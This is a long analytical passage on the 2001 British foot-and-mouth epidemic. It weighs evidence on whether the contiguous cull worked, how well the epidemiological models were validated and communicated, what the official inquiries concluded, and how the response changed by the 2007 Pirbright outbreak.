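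The simulations without a contiguous cull also assume that nothing else would have changed. Donaldson argues that the cull took scarce vets and support staff away from more important work. Without it, some of those staff could have killed infected herds sooner, traced more contacts or inspected neighbouring farms. Tildesley and colleagues kept the delays and the other culls at their 2001 levels, so their comparison probably overstates the cull's benefit. Nobody has shown how large this effect would be.

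Better tracing might have helped a good deal, because tracing in the fitted model was little better than guesswork. The fitted values of f, the model's measure of tracing, were between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 means guesswork. With f at 0.87 and the other numbers from the earlier example of two Cumbrian farms, vets would cull the neighbour as a dangerous contact 46% of the time if it was infected and 38% if it was healthy. This may accurately describe overstretched vets in 2001, but it does not show what they could have done with more time.

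The simulations also don't compare the cull fairly with faster slaughter, because the model assumes constant infectiousness, which understates the value of killing infected herds quickly. Meeting the 24/48-hour target without any contiguous cull reduced the average total from 13,145 farms to 11,894, while a random contiguous cull with the real delays reduced it to 10,413.

The simulated cull was also more thorough than the one in Cumbria. In the model, each contiguous farm had a 70% to 90% chance of being culled, depending on the region. In Cumbria, vets culled 662 farms as contiguous premises for 892 infected premises, or fewer than one per infected farm. Infected farms in a cluster share neighbours, which explains part of the difference, but probably not all.

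Public accounts of the modelling rarely included such qualifications. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013), a study of how scientists and officials discussed uncertainty in disease models, quotes King telling a parliamentary inquiry that modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under different controls. It contrasts this with a scientific paper that described the same model only as a way to explore the expected impact of different strategies. The modelling paper's wording is more accurate, because the simulations show what follows from a set of assumptions.

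### How many of the culled farms were infected

Critics often point out that nearly all the culled neighbouring farms were healthy, and the best estimates support them. Chis Ster and Ferguson calculated the probability that each pre-emptively culled farm had an unreported infection. For each day before the cull, they multiplied the farm's risk of infection that day by the probability that the infection would still be unreported when the slaughter team arrived. If a farm's daily risk is 0.2% and infections take nine days on average to be reported, the chance that it has a hidden infection on the day of the cull is about 9 × 0.2%, or 1.8%.

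| Reason for the cull | Farms | Estimated infected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous premises | 3,103 | 62 | 2% |
| Dangerous contacts | 1,287 | 19 | 1.5% |
| 3 km and other local culls | 3,067 | 16 | 0.5% |

The figure for dangerous contacts is probably too low, because the calculation uses only a farm's animals and its distance from infected premises. It leaves out whatever made a vet suspect the farm. If those reasons for suspicion tripled the risk, about 59 of these farms (4.6%) would have been infected. Tildesley and colleagues cite later work, including a 2009 analysis by Chis Ster, Singh and Ferguson, which also suggested that perhaps only a few per cent of pre-emptively culled farms were infected.

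The limited field evidence agrees. In Dumfries and Galloway, Thrusfield and colleagues report no sign of infection on any farm in the contiguous cull, and vets declared only three farms in the 3 km cull infected premises. Mansley reports that blood tests on 115 flocks from the 3 km cull found antibodies in two. In one of these, only one sheep in 32 was positive, and weakly so, which may be why Mansley and colleagues later counted a single infected flock.

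Finding no infection on contiguous farms is weaker evidence than it seems, because a herd that caught the virus two days earlier might have neither blisters nor antibodies. The samples are also small. If 2% of farms were infected, a sample of 100 would contain no infected farm about one time in eight.

The contiguous cull could have helped even if only a small share of the culled farms were infected, because a few undetected infections can start long chains. Suppose R would have been 0.9 without the cull. Each hidden infection would then have led to ten infected farms, including itself, so removing 62 of them immediately could have saved about 620 farms. But 3,103 contiguous farms were culled. Removing hidden infections would have saved that many farms only if R had been about 0.98, and even that assumes slaughter teams always arrived before an infected farm could infect others.

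If the cull saved more farms than it emptied, it must therefore have done so mainly by thinning out the farms the virus could infect. Tildesley and colleagues suggest that this is why even badly chosen culls helped in their simulations. Chis Ster and Ferguson note that vaccination would have had the same kind of effect.

### Comparing places that culled differently

The size of the contiguous cull varied so much between areas that vets could look for its effect in the field data. In *Relationship of speed of slaughter on infected premises and intensity of culling*, Paterson, Mansley and colleagues (2004) studied the three largest clusters in England, which were in Cumbria, the South West, and the area around Settle and Clitheroe. They calculated how fast the disease spread in each seven-day period and compared this with the speed of slaughter on infected premises and the number of other farms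 culled.

The measure of spread was the number of farms where the first blisters appeared in one week, divided by the number in the week before. Faster slaughter went with slower spread in two of the three clusters. For Cumbria the fitted line was:

spread = 0.05 + 0.26 × average days from first blister to the end of slaughter, in the previous week

The line gives 1.09 for an average of four days, so the outbreak grows, and 0.83 for three days, so it shrinks. Culling non-contiguous farms, mostly traced contacts, was significantly related to spread in one cluster, while contiguous culling was not significantly related to spread in any of them. Thrusfield and colleagues reached similar conclusions for Dumfries and Galloway.

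These results strongly support fast slaughter, but they don't show that the contiguous cull was ineffective. In all three English clusters, spread was slightly lower in weeks with more contiguous culling. In Cumbria, each extra contiguous farm culled per infected farm was associated with a fall of 0.08 in the measure of spread. At that rate, three extra farms per case would lower it by 0.24, more than the reduction that would have prevented 900 cases in the calculation above. Chance could easily have produced a relationship this weak, because the data covered only 31 weeks in Cumbria, 16 in the South West and ten in Settle. The analysis can't distinguish a reduction of 0.24 from zero, so it can't rule out the benefit in the simulations.

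The method has other problems, which do not all bias the result in the same direction. It compared each week's spread with that week's contiguous culling, although the main effect of thinning comes later, and this would hide some of the benefit. But when slaughter teams are busy, a sudden rise in cases lowers the number of culls per case, which makes culling look more effective than it is. Slaughter also became faster around the time the contiguous cull expanded, and because the vets tested each factor on its own, they could not fully separate the two effects.

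North Cumbria is the hardest case for the modellers to explain. According to Mansley, the area had 700 infected premises but no contiguous cull, and half of all farms kept their stock. Its epidemic curve still looked the same as the rest of the country's. Woolhouse's own team estimated that R in Cumbria fell below 1 in the week beginning 28 March, more than three weeks before contiguous culling there became at all intensive.

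But north Cumbria did have the 3 km cull. Chis Ster and Ferguson count 1,846 Cumbrian sheep farms that lost all their sheep in it, 79% of the county's total, so north Cumbria isn't evidence of what would have happened without any large pre-emptive cull. This is only a partial defence, because the same researchers attribute about nine in ten infections to cattle, which the 3 km cull left alive. A modeller could also reply that Cumbria had 44% of Britain's infected premises partly because it culled so few neighbouring farms. The shape of the epidemic curve isn't enough to tell whether that is true, because a large epidemic and a small one can rise and fall at the same rate.

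Dumfries and Galloway is just as hard to interpret. *The foot-and-mouth disease epidemic in Dumfries and Galloway, 2001. 1*, by Thrusfield, Mansley and colleagues, reports that the region's epidemic was over by 23 May, after 177 infected premises. Vets there usually killed infected herds within a day of confirmation and dangerous contacts within two days. That speed fits the case for traditional methods, but the region also had both of the new culls.

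The lack of random assignment of policies weakens all these comparisons. How much an area culled depended on how bad its outbreak was, how many vets it had and how strongly its farmers resisted. If the ministry had drawn lots to decide which disease control centres would start the contiguous cull a week later, researchers would have had a much fairer comparison.

### The long tail

The cull's supporters would expect it to have shortened the epidemic, so any benefit should also have appeared in the months after April. But cases levelled off at five to ten a day for a month from 26 April, and nearly 400 infected premises were confirmed between May and September. Many were in new areas far from earlier cases. Mansley reports that investigators often could not find the source, but suspected contaminated people and vehicles, as well as unnoticed infection in sheep.

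A contiguous cull can't stop a lorry from carrying the virus 50 kilometres, although it can reduce the number of farms where the lorry might pick it up. The cull also didn't quickly stop local spread around Settle, where the policy was in force before the first case. Vets there culled at least two contiguous farms per infected farm in every week analysed, yet the number of new cases rose in about as many weeks as it fell. By then the government had allowed vets to spare cattle, so these results apply to the weaker version of the cull.

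Mansley also cites an analysis of Cumbria in which more than half of infections spread further than 1.5 kilometres, and argues that measures confined to contiguous farms were unlikely to stop the epidemic. But these measures were never meant to work alone. If other measures had left R at 1.5, preventing half of all infections would have cut it to 0.75.

Mansley and colleagues credit stricter hygiene with ending the epidemic. From 27 July the government created Restricted Infected Areas, where farmers and hauliers had to disinfect every vehicle entering or leaving a farm, officials accompanied milk tankers, and police patrolled to check compliance. Sheep shearers and contractors needed licences to work. The explanation is plausible because these measures fit what investigators had learned about how the virus spread. But the main evidence for it is that cases fell after the measures began,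 and the critics reject the same kind of evidence when others use it to defend the contiguous cull.

Even the date the epidemic ended is uncertain. Vets confirmed the last case on 30 September from clinical signs in sheep, but laboratory samples from that farm and the three previous cases were all negative.

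## How well the models predicted the epidemic

In April 2002 Ann Winterton, a Conservative MP, asked the government what percentage of error it had expected from its foot-and-mouth model. Elliot Morley, a junior minister, gave no percentage. According to Hansard's *Foot and Mouth*, he replied that the InterSpread model had accurately determined the epidemic's final size and that results from all the models were "broadly consistent". Four years later Kitching and colleagues called the models behind the culling unvalidated. The disagreement is partly over the word "validation", which epidemiologists use for at least three different comparisons.

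### What counts as validation

Christley and colleagues take their list of ways to check a model from a good-practice guide that Woolhouse helped to write. A modeller can compare the model's output with independent data (data not used to build the model), with the data used to fit it, or with the output of other models.

Independent data are the hardest test of a model, because a wrong model has a real chance of failing. But a new epidemic rarely has a close precedent that could supply such data. In 2001 the only independent data were the cases that vets reported after a team had made its forecast, and these could test only forecasts for the policy that officials followed.

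A model that can't reproduce the data it was fitted to is badly wrong, but a good fit is only weak evidence that a model is right, because models with quite different assumptions can fit the same epidemic and then give different predictions for a new policy. Christley and colleagues add that fitting usually treats the epidemic that happened as the average of the epidemics that could have happened. The 2001 epidemic was one of the two largest foot-and-mouth epidemics recorded in the UK. If bad luck made it so large, a model fitted to it will overestimate how easily the disease spreads, and may also overestimate the benefit of drastic control.

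In 2001 Keeling's group reported "very good overall agreement" between the average of its simulations and the reported cases, but acknowledged that the comparison was not independent. It attributed the remaining differences to over-reporting, biased farm data and the release of dairy cattle onto pasture in May. These explanations are plausible, but Christley and colleagues object that nobody had said beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure.

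Agreement between models is weak evidence when the teams share their data. According to the National Audit Office, the ministry's team, Imperial and Cambridge each calculated that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of infected premises had a 17% chance of later catching the disease. They used the same case records, so their agreement mainly shows that they calculated the figure correctly. One modeller whom Christley and colleagues interviewed worried that "there's no rogue group" and that the groups did not work very independently of each other.

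The models were also less consistent than Morley suggested. The ministry's team predicted that the epidemic could reach 4,000 cases in total, and that faster and wider culling might halve that number. Imperial's worst case of 29 March peaked at about 400 cases a day, enough to produce 4,000 in ten days. Both models' results supported culling neighbouring farms. But the main justification for such a drastic measure was how bad the epidemic would be without it, and the models' forecasts of that differed greatly.

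*Approaches for evaluating veterinary epidemiological models* (2011) argues that evaluation should examine a model closely enough for people to use it with an appropriate degree of confidence, rather than try to show that it is true. The appropriate degree depends on the decision. *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* points out that policymakers need to choose the best control measure, so forecast accuracy is not the best way to judge a model's success. A model that overstates the cases under every policy by half will still rank the policies correctly, and getting the case curve right under one policy doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

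### The March projection and the cases that followed

Imperial's chart of 29 March had three curves, and ministers were choosing between A and C. Curve A assumed that slaughter took several days, curve B assumed slaughter on infected premises without a neighbour cull, and curve C assumed that vets met the 24/48-hour target. The team estimated that about three-quarters of farms in affected areas would be infected and culled under curve A, and a fifth under curve C.

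Later cases followed curve C quite closely, although the National Audit Office notes that they fell more sharply at first. King showed a similar chart to a parliamentary inquiry and told MPs that it was "not bad agreement". His description was right, and the comparison was with independent data. Simply extending the growth of mid-March would have given a badly wrong forecast.

But officials did not fully carry out the policy that curve C assumed. After 27 March, they completed slaughter within 24 hours of the report on only 51% of infected premises, though they did so within 36 hours on 86%. They met the 48-hour target on 45% of contiguous farms and took more than 72 hours on 37%. They never slaughtered the animals on a seventh of the contiguous farms they had designated. Imperial later calculated that meeting both targets from 1 April would have reduced the number of infected premises by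 16%. So if curve C had accurately forecast the epidemic under full compliance, real cases should have run a little above it, but at first they ran below it. The close match probably came from errors that cancelled out, because the model overestimated both the spread of the disease and how promptly the animals would be slaughtered.

Other forecasts from that spring had dates or totals attached, so we can score them too.

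| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's team, 12 March | More than 1,600 detected infected farms by early April | About 1,000 |
| Ministry's team, by 23 March | Up to 4,000 cases in total, or perhaps half that with faster and wider culling | 2,026 |
| Imperial forecast that King presented on 4 April | New cases could fall below ten a day by 14 June | Five to ten a day from 26 April |
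| Graph that King showed MPs on 25 April | Epidemic over by 7 June | Last case on 30 September |

Morley's claim about InterSpread fits the second row very well. But on 12 March ministers also received an estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 cases, and a forecast that would have put the total most of the way through that range by early April. A team that issues several forecasts will probably get one of them nearly right, so choosing the best one afterwards doesn't test how well the team predicts.

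The forecast of 12 March was too high, and the two from April erred in opposite directions, predicting too slow a decline and underestimating the tail. Overestimates are common before an epidemic peaks. *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* describes tests on Australia's 2007 equine influenza outbreak, with forecasts made at three points for four regional clusters. The early forecasts were more uncertain or tended to be too high, and accuracy improved once the peak had formed.

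Small errors in the estimated growth rate explain much of this. If cases doubled every 12 days instead of every nine, the projected 1,000 cases a day in early May would fall to about 430. A change of that size could account for the cut in Imperial's worst case by 29 March, after the team refined its model and got more data from the ministry.

### Why a matching curve does not show that the cull worked

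The epidemics in curves A and B never happened, and neither did the much larger one simulated on the University of Warwick page, with culling on infected farms only.

A match with curve C supports the cull only if cases would have looked different without the cull. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a minister starts with even odds that the cull was necessary, and that a necessary cull had an 80% chance of producing a decline like the one that followed. If that decline had a 20% chance of happening without any effect from the cull, the match raises the odds to four to one. If it had a 60% chance, the odds rise only to four to three. The chart doesn't show how likely the decline was without any effect from the cull, which is the point in dispute.

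A serious rival explanation is that traditional measures controlled the spread before the contiguous cull began, as Mansley and colleagues argued in 2011. King had addressed the timing years earlier, in a paper for two of the official inquiries. According to the National Audit Office, he considered it entirely consistent with a significant effect of the cull, because culled farms with hidden infections never entered the case records. He may be right, but the timing and the match with curve C are also consistent with a small effect.

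A curve with no farms in it at all can rise and fall like the real epidemic. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* uses one called the generalized Richards model to forecast cases past the peak:

new cases per day = r × C^p × (1 − (C / K)^a)

C is the number of cases so far, K is the final total, and r, p and a set the shape of the curve. When p and a both equal 1, the curve is symmetrical and the final total is twice the value of C at the peak. About 820 farms had confirmed cases by 30 March, so this rule gives a total of about 1,640, which is 19% too low. The rule works only once the peak is known to have passed, and few people could have been sure of that on 30 March. Still, it came fairly close without including the effects of vets, neighbouring farms or culls, so a model can forecast the decline well even if it has the causes wrong.

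### Predicting which farms would report the disease

Tildesley and colleagues carried out a much more detailed test in 2008. They ran the Cambridge-Edinburgh model from 23 February until each simulated epidemic died out, then compared each farm's simulated fate with what had happened to it in 2001. They had fitted the model to regional totals, not to the fates of individual farms, so this test was harder to pass than a check against the fitting data. It was not fully independent, because the regional totals and the farm records came from the same epidemic. The simulations also started with farms that were infected but undetected on 23 February. The team inferred these infections from later reports, so nobody could have made the same forecasts at the time.

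The table gives the average result. "Reported" means that the farm reported the disease, and "culled" means that it lost animals without reporting it.

| What happened in 2001 | Reported in the model | Culled in the model | Unaffected in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 230 | 733 | 995 |
| Culled | 519 | 1,962 | 5,703 |
| Unaffected | 1,323 | 4,977 | 171,982 |

Tildesley and colleagues calculate that the model placed 92.5% of farms in the right category, with 95% of runs scoring between 91.7% and 93.2%. Most farms in Britain were never affected, so a prediction that every farm would escape would have been right for 178,282 of the 188,424 farms, or 94.6%, without identifying a single case. That is higher than the model scored in almost any run. The team acknowledges that unaffected farms dominate the figure and concentrates on the farms that reported the disease.

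The average run identified 230 of those 1,958 farms, or 12%. Picking the same number of farms at random would have found about 1%, so the model did roughly 11 times better than chance. Another 733 lost their animals in a simulated cull, so about half of the farms that reported the disease were either identified or culled in the average run.

To see how much accuracy to expect, Tildesley and colleagues compared pairs of runs with identical settings. One run identified only 13.5% of the farms that reported the disease in the other. The model can't be expected to predict the real epidemic better than one of its runs predicts another, so its 12% accuracy for the real epidemic was close to the limit. They conclude that most of the error came from chance in transmission.

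That conclusion depends on the model having the right amount of randomness. A model that assigned infections at random would identify about 1% of cases in the real epidemic and about 1% in another of its own runs, so it would reach its ceiling without containing any information about how foot-and-mouth spreads. Tildesley and colleagues accept that accuracy and repeatability can agree even when a model captures little of the spatial pattern, but they rely on other evidence that theirs captured it well. They also expect more biological detail to make the runs more alike, which would raise the ceiling.

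The odds ratio also measures how well the model separated farms that reported the disease from farms that did not. In the average run, 230 of the farms the model picked reported the disease and 1,842 did not. Among the other farms, 1,728 reported it and 184,624 did not. The odds of reporting the disease were therefore about 13 times as high for the picked farms as for the others. A ratio of 1 would mean the model's picks were no better than chance.

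| Region | Model against 2001 | Model against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Cumbria | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Devon | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Rest of England | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Wales | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Scotland | 26.1 | 27.4 |

The national figure is high largely because it is easy to tell that a farm in Cumbria was at greater risk than one in Kent. Within Cumbria, the farms the model picked had less than twice the odds of reporting the disease that other farms had, but the model predicted its own simulated epidemics there no better than the real one. In the rest of England and in Wales, it predicted the real epidemic only about half as well as its simulated ones, so it was probably missing something about how the disease spread in those places, although the Welsh estimates are very uncertain.

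The model did better over shorter periods. When the team restarted it from the known cases and ran it for two weeks, the average odds ratio in Cumbria rose to 13.8. Even so, it identified only 4% to 10% of the farms that reported the disease in those two weeks, against a ceiling of 4.5% to 14%. The odds ratio could be high while the share of farms identified was low because at most a few hundred of Britain's 188,000 livestock farms reported the disease in any fortnight. Such a forecast could help a ministry decide where to send its vets, but a farmer could not use it to find out whether his herd would be next. In the tests on equine influenza, predictions of broad patterns of risk were also more accurate than predictions for individual premises.

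Poor accuracy on individual farms doesn't refute the case for the contiguous cull, because a model can estimate how much a cull will reduce infections overall without predicting which farms will be infected. Good accuracy would not have proved the case, since the predictions were compared only with what happened under the policy used in 2001.

### Why culls were harder to predict

The model identified 24% of the culled farms, twice its success rate with reported cases, mainly because there were far more culls to find. It could in principle have done much better, since two runs of the model could agree on more than 60% of culls over short periods. Tildesley and colleagues attribute the gap partly to human judgement, because the simulated authorities followed a fixed policy while the real ones decided case by case. For example, the National Audit Office reports that Wales let vets assess the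 risk on each farm from the outset, and that about a fifth of affected farmers in Devon asked officials to reconsider a cull.

The model's approximate map of farm boundaries may also explain some of the gap. Every run used the same map, so two runs could both cull a farm that did not actually border an infected one. Whatever the cause, estimates of what the contiguous cull achieved depend on the simulated culls, the part of the model that fell furthest short of its ceiling.

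### Missed cases and false alarms

Averaging many runs of a model reduces the effect of chance. Tildesley and colleagues ran the model 250 times and counted how often each farm reported the disease. They then flagged every farm that reported it in more than a chosen share of runs.

| Farms flagged | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those reporting in one average run | 230 | 1,730 | 1,840 |
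| Those reporting in more than 17.5% of runs | About 500 | About 1,500 | About 1,500 |
| Those reporting in more than 12% of runs | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 4,000 |

Using the 17.5% threshold instead of a single run doubles the number of cases found and slightly reduces false alarms. After that, finding more cases means more false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 12% finds another 500 cases but adds 2,500 false alarms, or five for each extra case.

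Tildesley and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 14% gives the fewest errors per case found. Their calculation counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. Five extra vet visits to find one more infected farm may be worthwhile, but if the animals on every flagged farm are slaughtered, the same threshold means killing those on five more healthy farms. The team also chose these thresholds using the outcome of the epidemic, so an official in March 2001 would not have known how many cases a given threshold would miss.

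### What modellers told different audiences

Christley and colleagues studied how people talked about such errors. They drew on 24 interviews with modellers, other scientists, policymakers and advisers, and on scientific papers, textbooks, policy documents and inquiry reports. They found that modellers described the same kinds of uncertainty quite differently to different audiences.

Their clearest example concerns predictions for individual farms. In a paper on the 2001 epidemic, Chis Ster, Singh and Ferguson (2009) reported that their model could "in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected". A year later, a report for Defra that shared an author with the paper described farm-level results as too uncertain to be of much use. The 2008 accuracy study tested a different model, but its 12% figure is much closer to the Defra report's description.

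Descriptions of the farm data varied in the same way. Keeling's group wrote in 2001 that the data offered an unusual opportunity, and listed seven kinds of uncertainty in an online supplement. In an interview, a modeller said the people who kept the farm database cared so little about coordinates that a farm might appear in the middle of the North Sea.

Some modellers explained why they were careful about what they said. One called it "quite a hard trick" to persuade a policymaker to rely on a model while explaining that the model is wrong. Another feared that ministers would ignore important advice if it came with too many qualifications. The people who used the results often could not check them. One assumed that scientists had verified a model by the time it arrived, and another admitted being less interested in uncertainty when a decision had already been made and only needed supporting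 evidence.

Christley and colleagues conclude from this that a model's authority may at times come mainly from its role in the surrounding politics rather than from beliefs about its quality. The events of 2001 give this view some support. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, a comparison of the epidemic with COVID-19, describes how the public took every rise in cases as a failure to act firmly, although no measure could show results for at least one incubation period. A model that recommended a firm, simple rule was therefore very useful to ministers. The government also accepted the Science Group's advice on culling but not its unanimous advice on vaccination, so scientific backing was evidently not enough to get advice adopted.

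The conclusion may not apply broadly. The study quotes selected passages and does not count how often modellers changed their account. Some interviews covered modelling only briefly. Textbooks, research papers and government reports are written to answer different questions, so differences in emphasis between them may not be strategic. The contrast between culling and vaccination is only one comparison, and vaccination had drawbacks of its own.

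The sequence of events in March is the best evidence that the models had some influence on policy beyond justifying decisions already made. One modeller told Christley and colleagues that the models had generally reinforced such decisions. That is consistent with the 3 km cull but not with the contiguous cull, which the government adopted two days after Scudamore dismissed the projections on 21 March. Ministers may well have found the projections convenient, but the projections had also persuaded King, who had no earlier culling policy to defend.

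## What the inquiries concluded and how official modelling changed

The government turned the modellers' projections into policy within days, and official inquiries spent much of the following year examining how it had handled the epidemic. They agreed that the government had responded late, with poor information and no plan for an outbreak of that size. But they disagreed about the contiguous cull, and none of them was asked to test the models.

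### What each inquiry examined

Iain Anderson's Lessons to be Learned Inquiry had six months to judge how the government had handled the epidemic. His team received 576 written submissions and invited more than 100 people to interviews. He wrote that it was not his job to research the veterinary and epidemiological data, and he left the science of vaccination and most of the financial questions to others.

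The government also commissioned the Royal Society (2002), Britain's national academy of science, to review how to prevent and fight future livestock epidemics. The biologist Brian Follett chaired its committee of scientists, vets, farmers and consumer experts. The National Audit Office examined the contingency plans, the speed and effectiveness of disease control, and whether the money had been well spent. Parliamentary committees in London and Brussels held their own inquiries.

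The Anderson inquiry reviewed the 2001 epidemic but did not analyse the disease data, while the Royal Society assessed the science mainly to advise on future outbreaks. Both asked the government to release the data so that other researchers could analyse it.

### Where they agreed

Anderson considered the rapid slaughter of infected animals the most important measure, and pointed out that an official report had reached the same conclusion after the 1967–68 epidemic. He also found that nobody in command during the early days knew in enough detail what was happening on the ground. Vets had confirmed 479 cases by the time the government opened its Cabinet Office crisis committee.

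According to the National Audit Office, an internal report warned in 1998–99 that a rapid spread of foot-and-mouth could quickly overwhelm the State Veterinary Service. Anderson found that the service's concerns never reached ministers. The ministry had written detailed instructions for emergency vaccination but had not sent them to its local offices.

The Anderson inquiry concluded that Britain would have had a major epidemic even with a perfect response, because the virus had spread so widely before anyone noticed it. The National Audit Office thought it unrealistic to expect any plan to have coped with everything that happened. Anderson recommended that plans include instructions for what to do if an outbreak exceeds what they were designed for. A committee of the European Parliament recommended the same, according to The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread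 of foot-and-mouth*. The ministry's plan for ten infected farms had no such instructions, so officials had to work out what to do next during the emergency.

The Royal Society was the most enthusiastic about models. It called quantitative modelling an essential tool for preparing strategies before an outbreak and comparing control policies during one. But it made its support conditional on a central database of farms, animals and livestock movements, and arrangements for adding reliable disease data as an outbreak developed. It also wanted more work on the existing models and research into better ways of identifying dangerous contacts.

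Anderson recommended that officials agree on standard definitions of all important measurements in advance. In 2001, for example, people disagreed about when the 24 hours allowed for slaughter began.

Both inquiries also criticised the lack of earlier debate about culling. Anderson found that people had to argue about disease control during the epidemic, and that the government changed its culling policy at short notice and often explained the changes poorly. The Royal Society wanted Parliament to debate and approve the contingency plans and officials to rehearse them every year. It also wanted a formal review every three years.

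Poor records made it harder to learn from the decisions. *A Barbaric Policy* (Tennant, 2002), a farm owner's attack on the inquiry, quotes Anderson's finding that officials recorded some of the most important decisions "in the most perfunctory way and sometimes not at all". Anderson could find no scientific evidence behind the original Scottish plan for a 3 km cull. The Royal Society of Edinburgh, which held a separate inquiry, said that the state vets had advised the cull. The Independent reported Anderson's frustration at not finding out who had decided to extend the culling. Without those records, nobody can tell how much weight officials gave to the models, or whether anyone asked what would happen if the models were wrong.

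Tennant called the report "a feeble whitewash" and disputed one of its claims. Anderson had written that when vets slaughtered a herd on suspicion, they culled the neighbouring farms only if tests came back positive. Tennant replied that the ministry had started killing her neighbours' healthy animals before the results arrived, and that the results were negative. The ministry had classified her farm as infected premises on clinical signs, not as a suspected case, so the rule may not have applied to it. Even so, her account shows how a mistaken diagnosis could lead to the slaughter of several healthy herds before test results could show the error.

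### Where they disagreed about the contiguous cull

Anderson wrote in his summary that the 3 km and contiguous culls became very unpopular "despite their contribution to disease control". The summary does not estimate that contribution or separate the two policies. Supporters of the cull still treated the remark as a finding that it had worked. In a discussion summarised in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Lessons Learned from the 2001 Foot and Mouth Outbreak* (2002), one participant answered critics by saying that Anderson had agreed the contiguous cull worked. Anderson had not analysed the epidemic data himself, so his remark adds little to the evidence on the culls' effect.

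His wording was more cautious in 2008, when he called the policy highly contentious and wrote that it "was considered to be the only realistic approach at the time". This describes what people believed in March 2001, and they could have been wrong.

The Royal Society agreed with the modellers that traditional methods could fail, but disagreed about what to do next time. It argued that quick slaughter on infected premises and dangerous contacts would not always be enough, and that Britain had needed something more on five occasions in 80 years. The additional measure could be wider culling, to create a firebreak, or emergency vaccination. The Society described the contiguous cull as the firebreak of 2001, but preferred vaccination for future epidemics.

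The Royal Society was less sure about the first point two years later. Its follow-up review (Royal Society, 2004) reported that the first new analyses of the 2001 data credited rapid slaughter on infected premises and dangerous contacts, together with strict hygiene, and suggested that wider culling had not been cost-effective. Only one team had reported by then, and the Society wanted to see whether others would reach the same result and whether it would hold for other strains of the virus.

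The European Parliament's committee was more sceptical, and its draft report suggested that the culling might not have affected the spread of the disease. The National Audit Office recorded King's defence of the cull's timing. Because of these disagreements, ministers had little guidance on whether to cull neighbouring farms again. The inquiries did recommend several practical changes, and the agriculture department had published a full response and a detailed action plan by November 2002, according to the National Audit Office (2005).

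### How the plans changed

The case against vaccination weakened soon after the epidemic. Under the old international rules, a country that used emergency vaccination had to wait 12 months to regain full trading status, compared with three months if it used only culling. New tests could distinguish vaccinated animals from infected ones, so in May 2002 the international animal health organisation cut the wait after vaccination to six months, three months longer than after culling alone.

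The Royal Society wanted vaccinated animals to live and their meat to enter the food chain as normal. By 2004 the government had a decision tree for choosing between vaccination and further culling, and a contract for 50 vaccination teams, which could grow to 150 teams with 450 staff within five days. Under the Animal Health Act 2002, a minister who rejects emergency vaccination must publish the reasons before ordering pre-emptive slaughter. This was a substantial change from 2001, when the government had required broad support for vaccination but not for the contiguous cull.

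Officials tested the new plan in June 2004 in an exercise called Hornbeam, acting out days seven and eight of an imaginary outbreak, including the use of vaccination. The Royal Society welcomed the exercise but noted that it covered only one scenario. The exercise also left out the hardest stage of 2001, when the government decided on the contiguous cull more than four weeks after the first confirmed case.

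Arrangements for scientific advice changed too. Anderson had recommended a standing committee of scientists to advise in emergencies. The government set up an expert group, but all its members came from the agriculture department, its veterinary laboratories or the Institute for Animal Health, which ran Pirbright. The Royal Society objected that none of them were independent. This was the opposite of the weakness in 2001, when outside modellers had dominated the advice. Outsiders would now have to challenge the group through a separate body, the department's Science Advisory Council.

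A University of Reading review for the department in 2003 recommended using models for planning and training between outbreaks, with a more limited role during an outbreak. The department also considered setting up an independent consortium to run different models on the same data and compare their strengths and weaknesses. Such a comparison can reveal differences in the models' assumptions, but not errors in the data they share.

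Some recommendations made little progress. Ministers had laid the contingency plan before Parliament, but by the end of 2004 Parliament had still not debated it. The Royal Society noted that the plan's list of information to collect during an outbreak omitted vaccinations. It also remained concerned about how independent advice would reach decision-makers.

### The 2007 outbreak

Foot-and-mouth returned to Britain in August 2007, when the virus leaked from drains at the Pirbright site and reached cattle on a nearby farm in Surrey. The laboratory confirmed the disease shortly before 6pm on 3 August. The government immediately banned livestock movements nationwide, and its crisis committee met at 9pm. In 2001 the government had taken three days to impose the ban and a month to convene the committee.

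The 2007 outbreak infected only eight farms. In his second review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, Anderson (2008) judged the overall response good and much better than in 2001.

| Recommendation in 2002 | What Anderson found in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Prepare and rehearse contingency plans | The department had a detailed plan and followed it closely |
| Set up standing scientific advice | Scientists advised throughout, through several established groups |
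| Be ready to vaccinate | Teams were ready within five days, but ministers twice decided against using them |
| Clarify the law on culling | The 2002 Act covered culling of the kind used in 2001 |
| Improve data systems | The systems for guiding decisions were little different from those of 2001 |

Modellers now worked alongside vets and laboratory scientists in a National Experts Group, which met more than 20 times under the deputy chief veterinary officer. Officials used a cost-benefit model and advice on the risk of spread when they decided against vaccination. They slaughtered dangerous contacts and the animals on infected premises. Anderson reports that an improved genetic test, which could detect the virus before an animal showed obvious signs, reduced the pressure for pre-emptive culling. In 2001 the government had killed the animals on neighbouring farms partly because it had no quick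 way to tell which of them were infected.

In 2007, scientists at Pirbright used genetics to predict that there was at least one undiscovered infected farm between the August cases and a new case in September. The virus mutates as it passes from farm to farm, so scientists can compare samples to work out the order in which farms caught it. To use invented numbers, if the virus usually gains about four mutations each time it moves to a new farm, and samples from two farms differ by 12, there are probably other infected farms between them. During routine surveillance, vets then found a farm that fitted the prediction. This prediction could be tested much better than the 2001 projections of an epidemic without a cull, because inspectors could look for the missing farm.

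Officials still made a serious mistake when the chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over on 8 September. Three days later, a farmer outside the former surveillance zone reported a new suspected case. The declaration followed a formal risk assessment that used all the available veterinary and epidemiological knowledge, and it complied with European rules. Anderson nevertheless called it wrong, because it lengthened the outbreak and added to the cost. It also weakened the department's authority with farmers, who became impatient and more willing to challenge officials.

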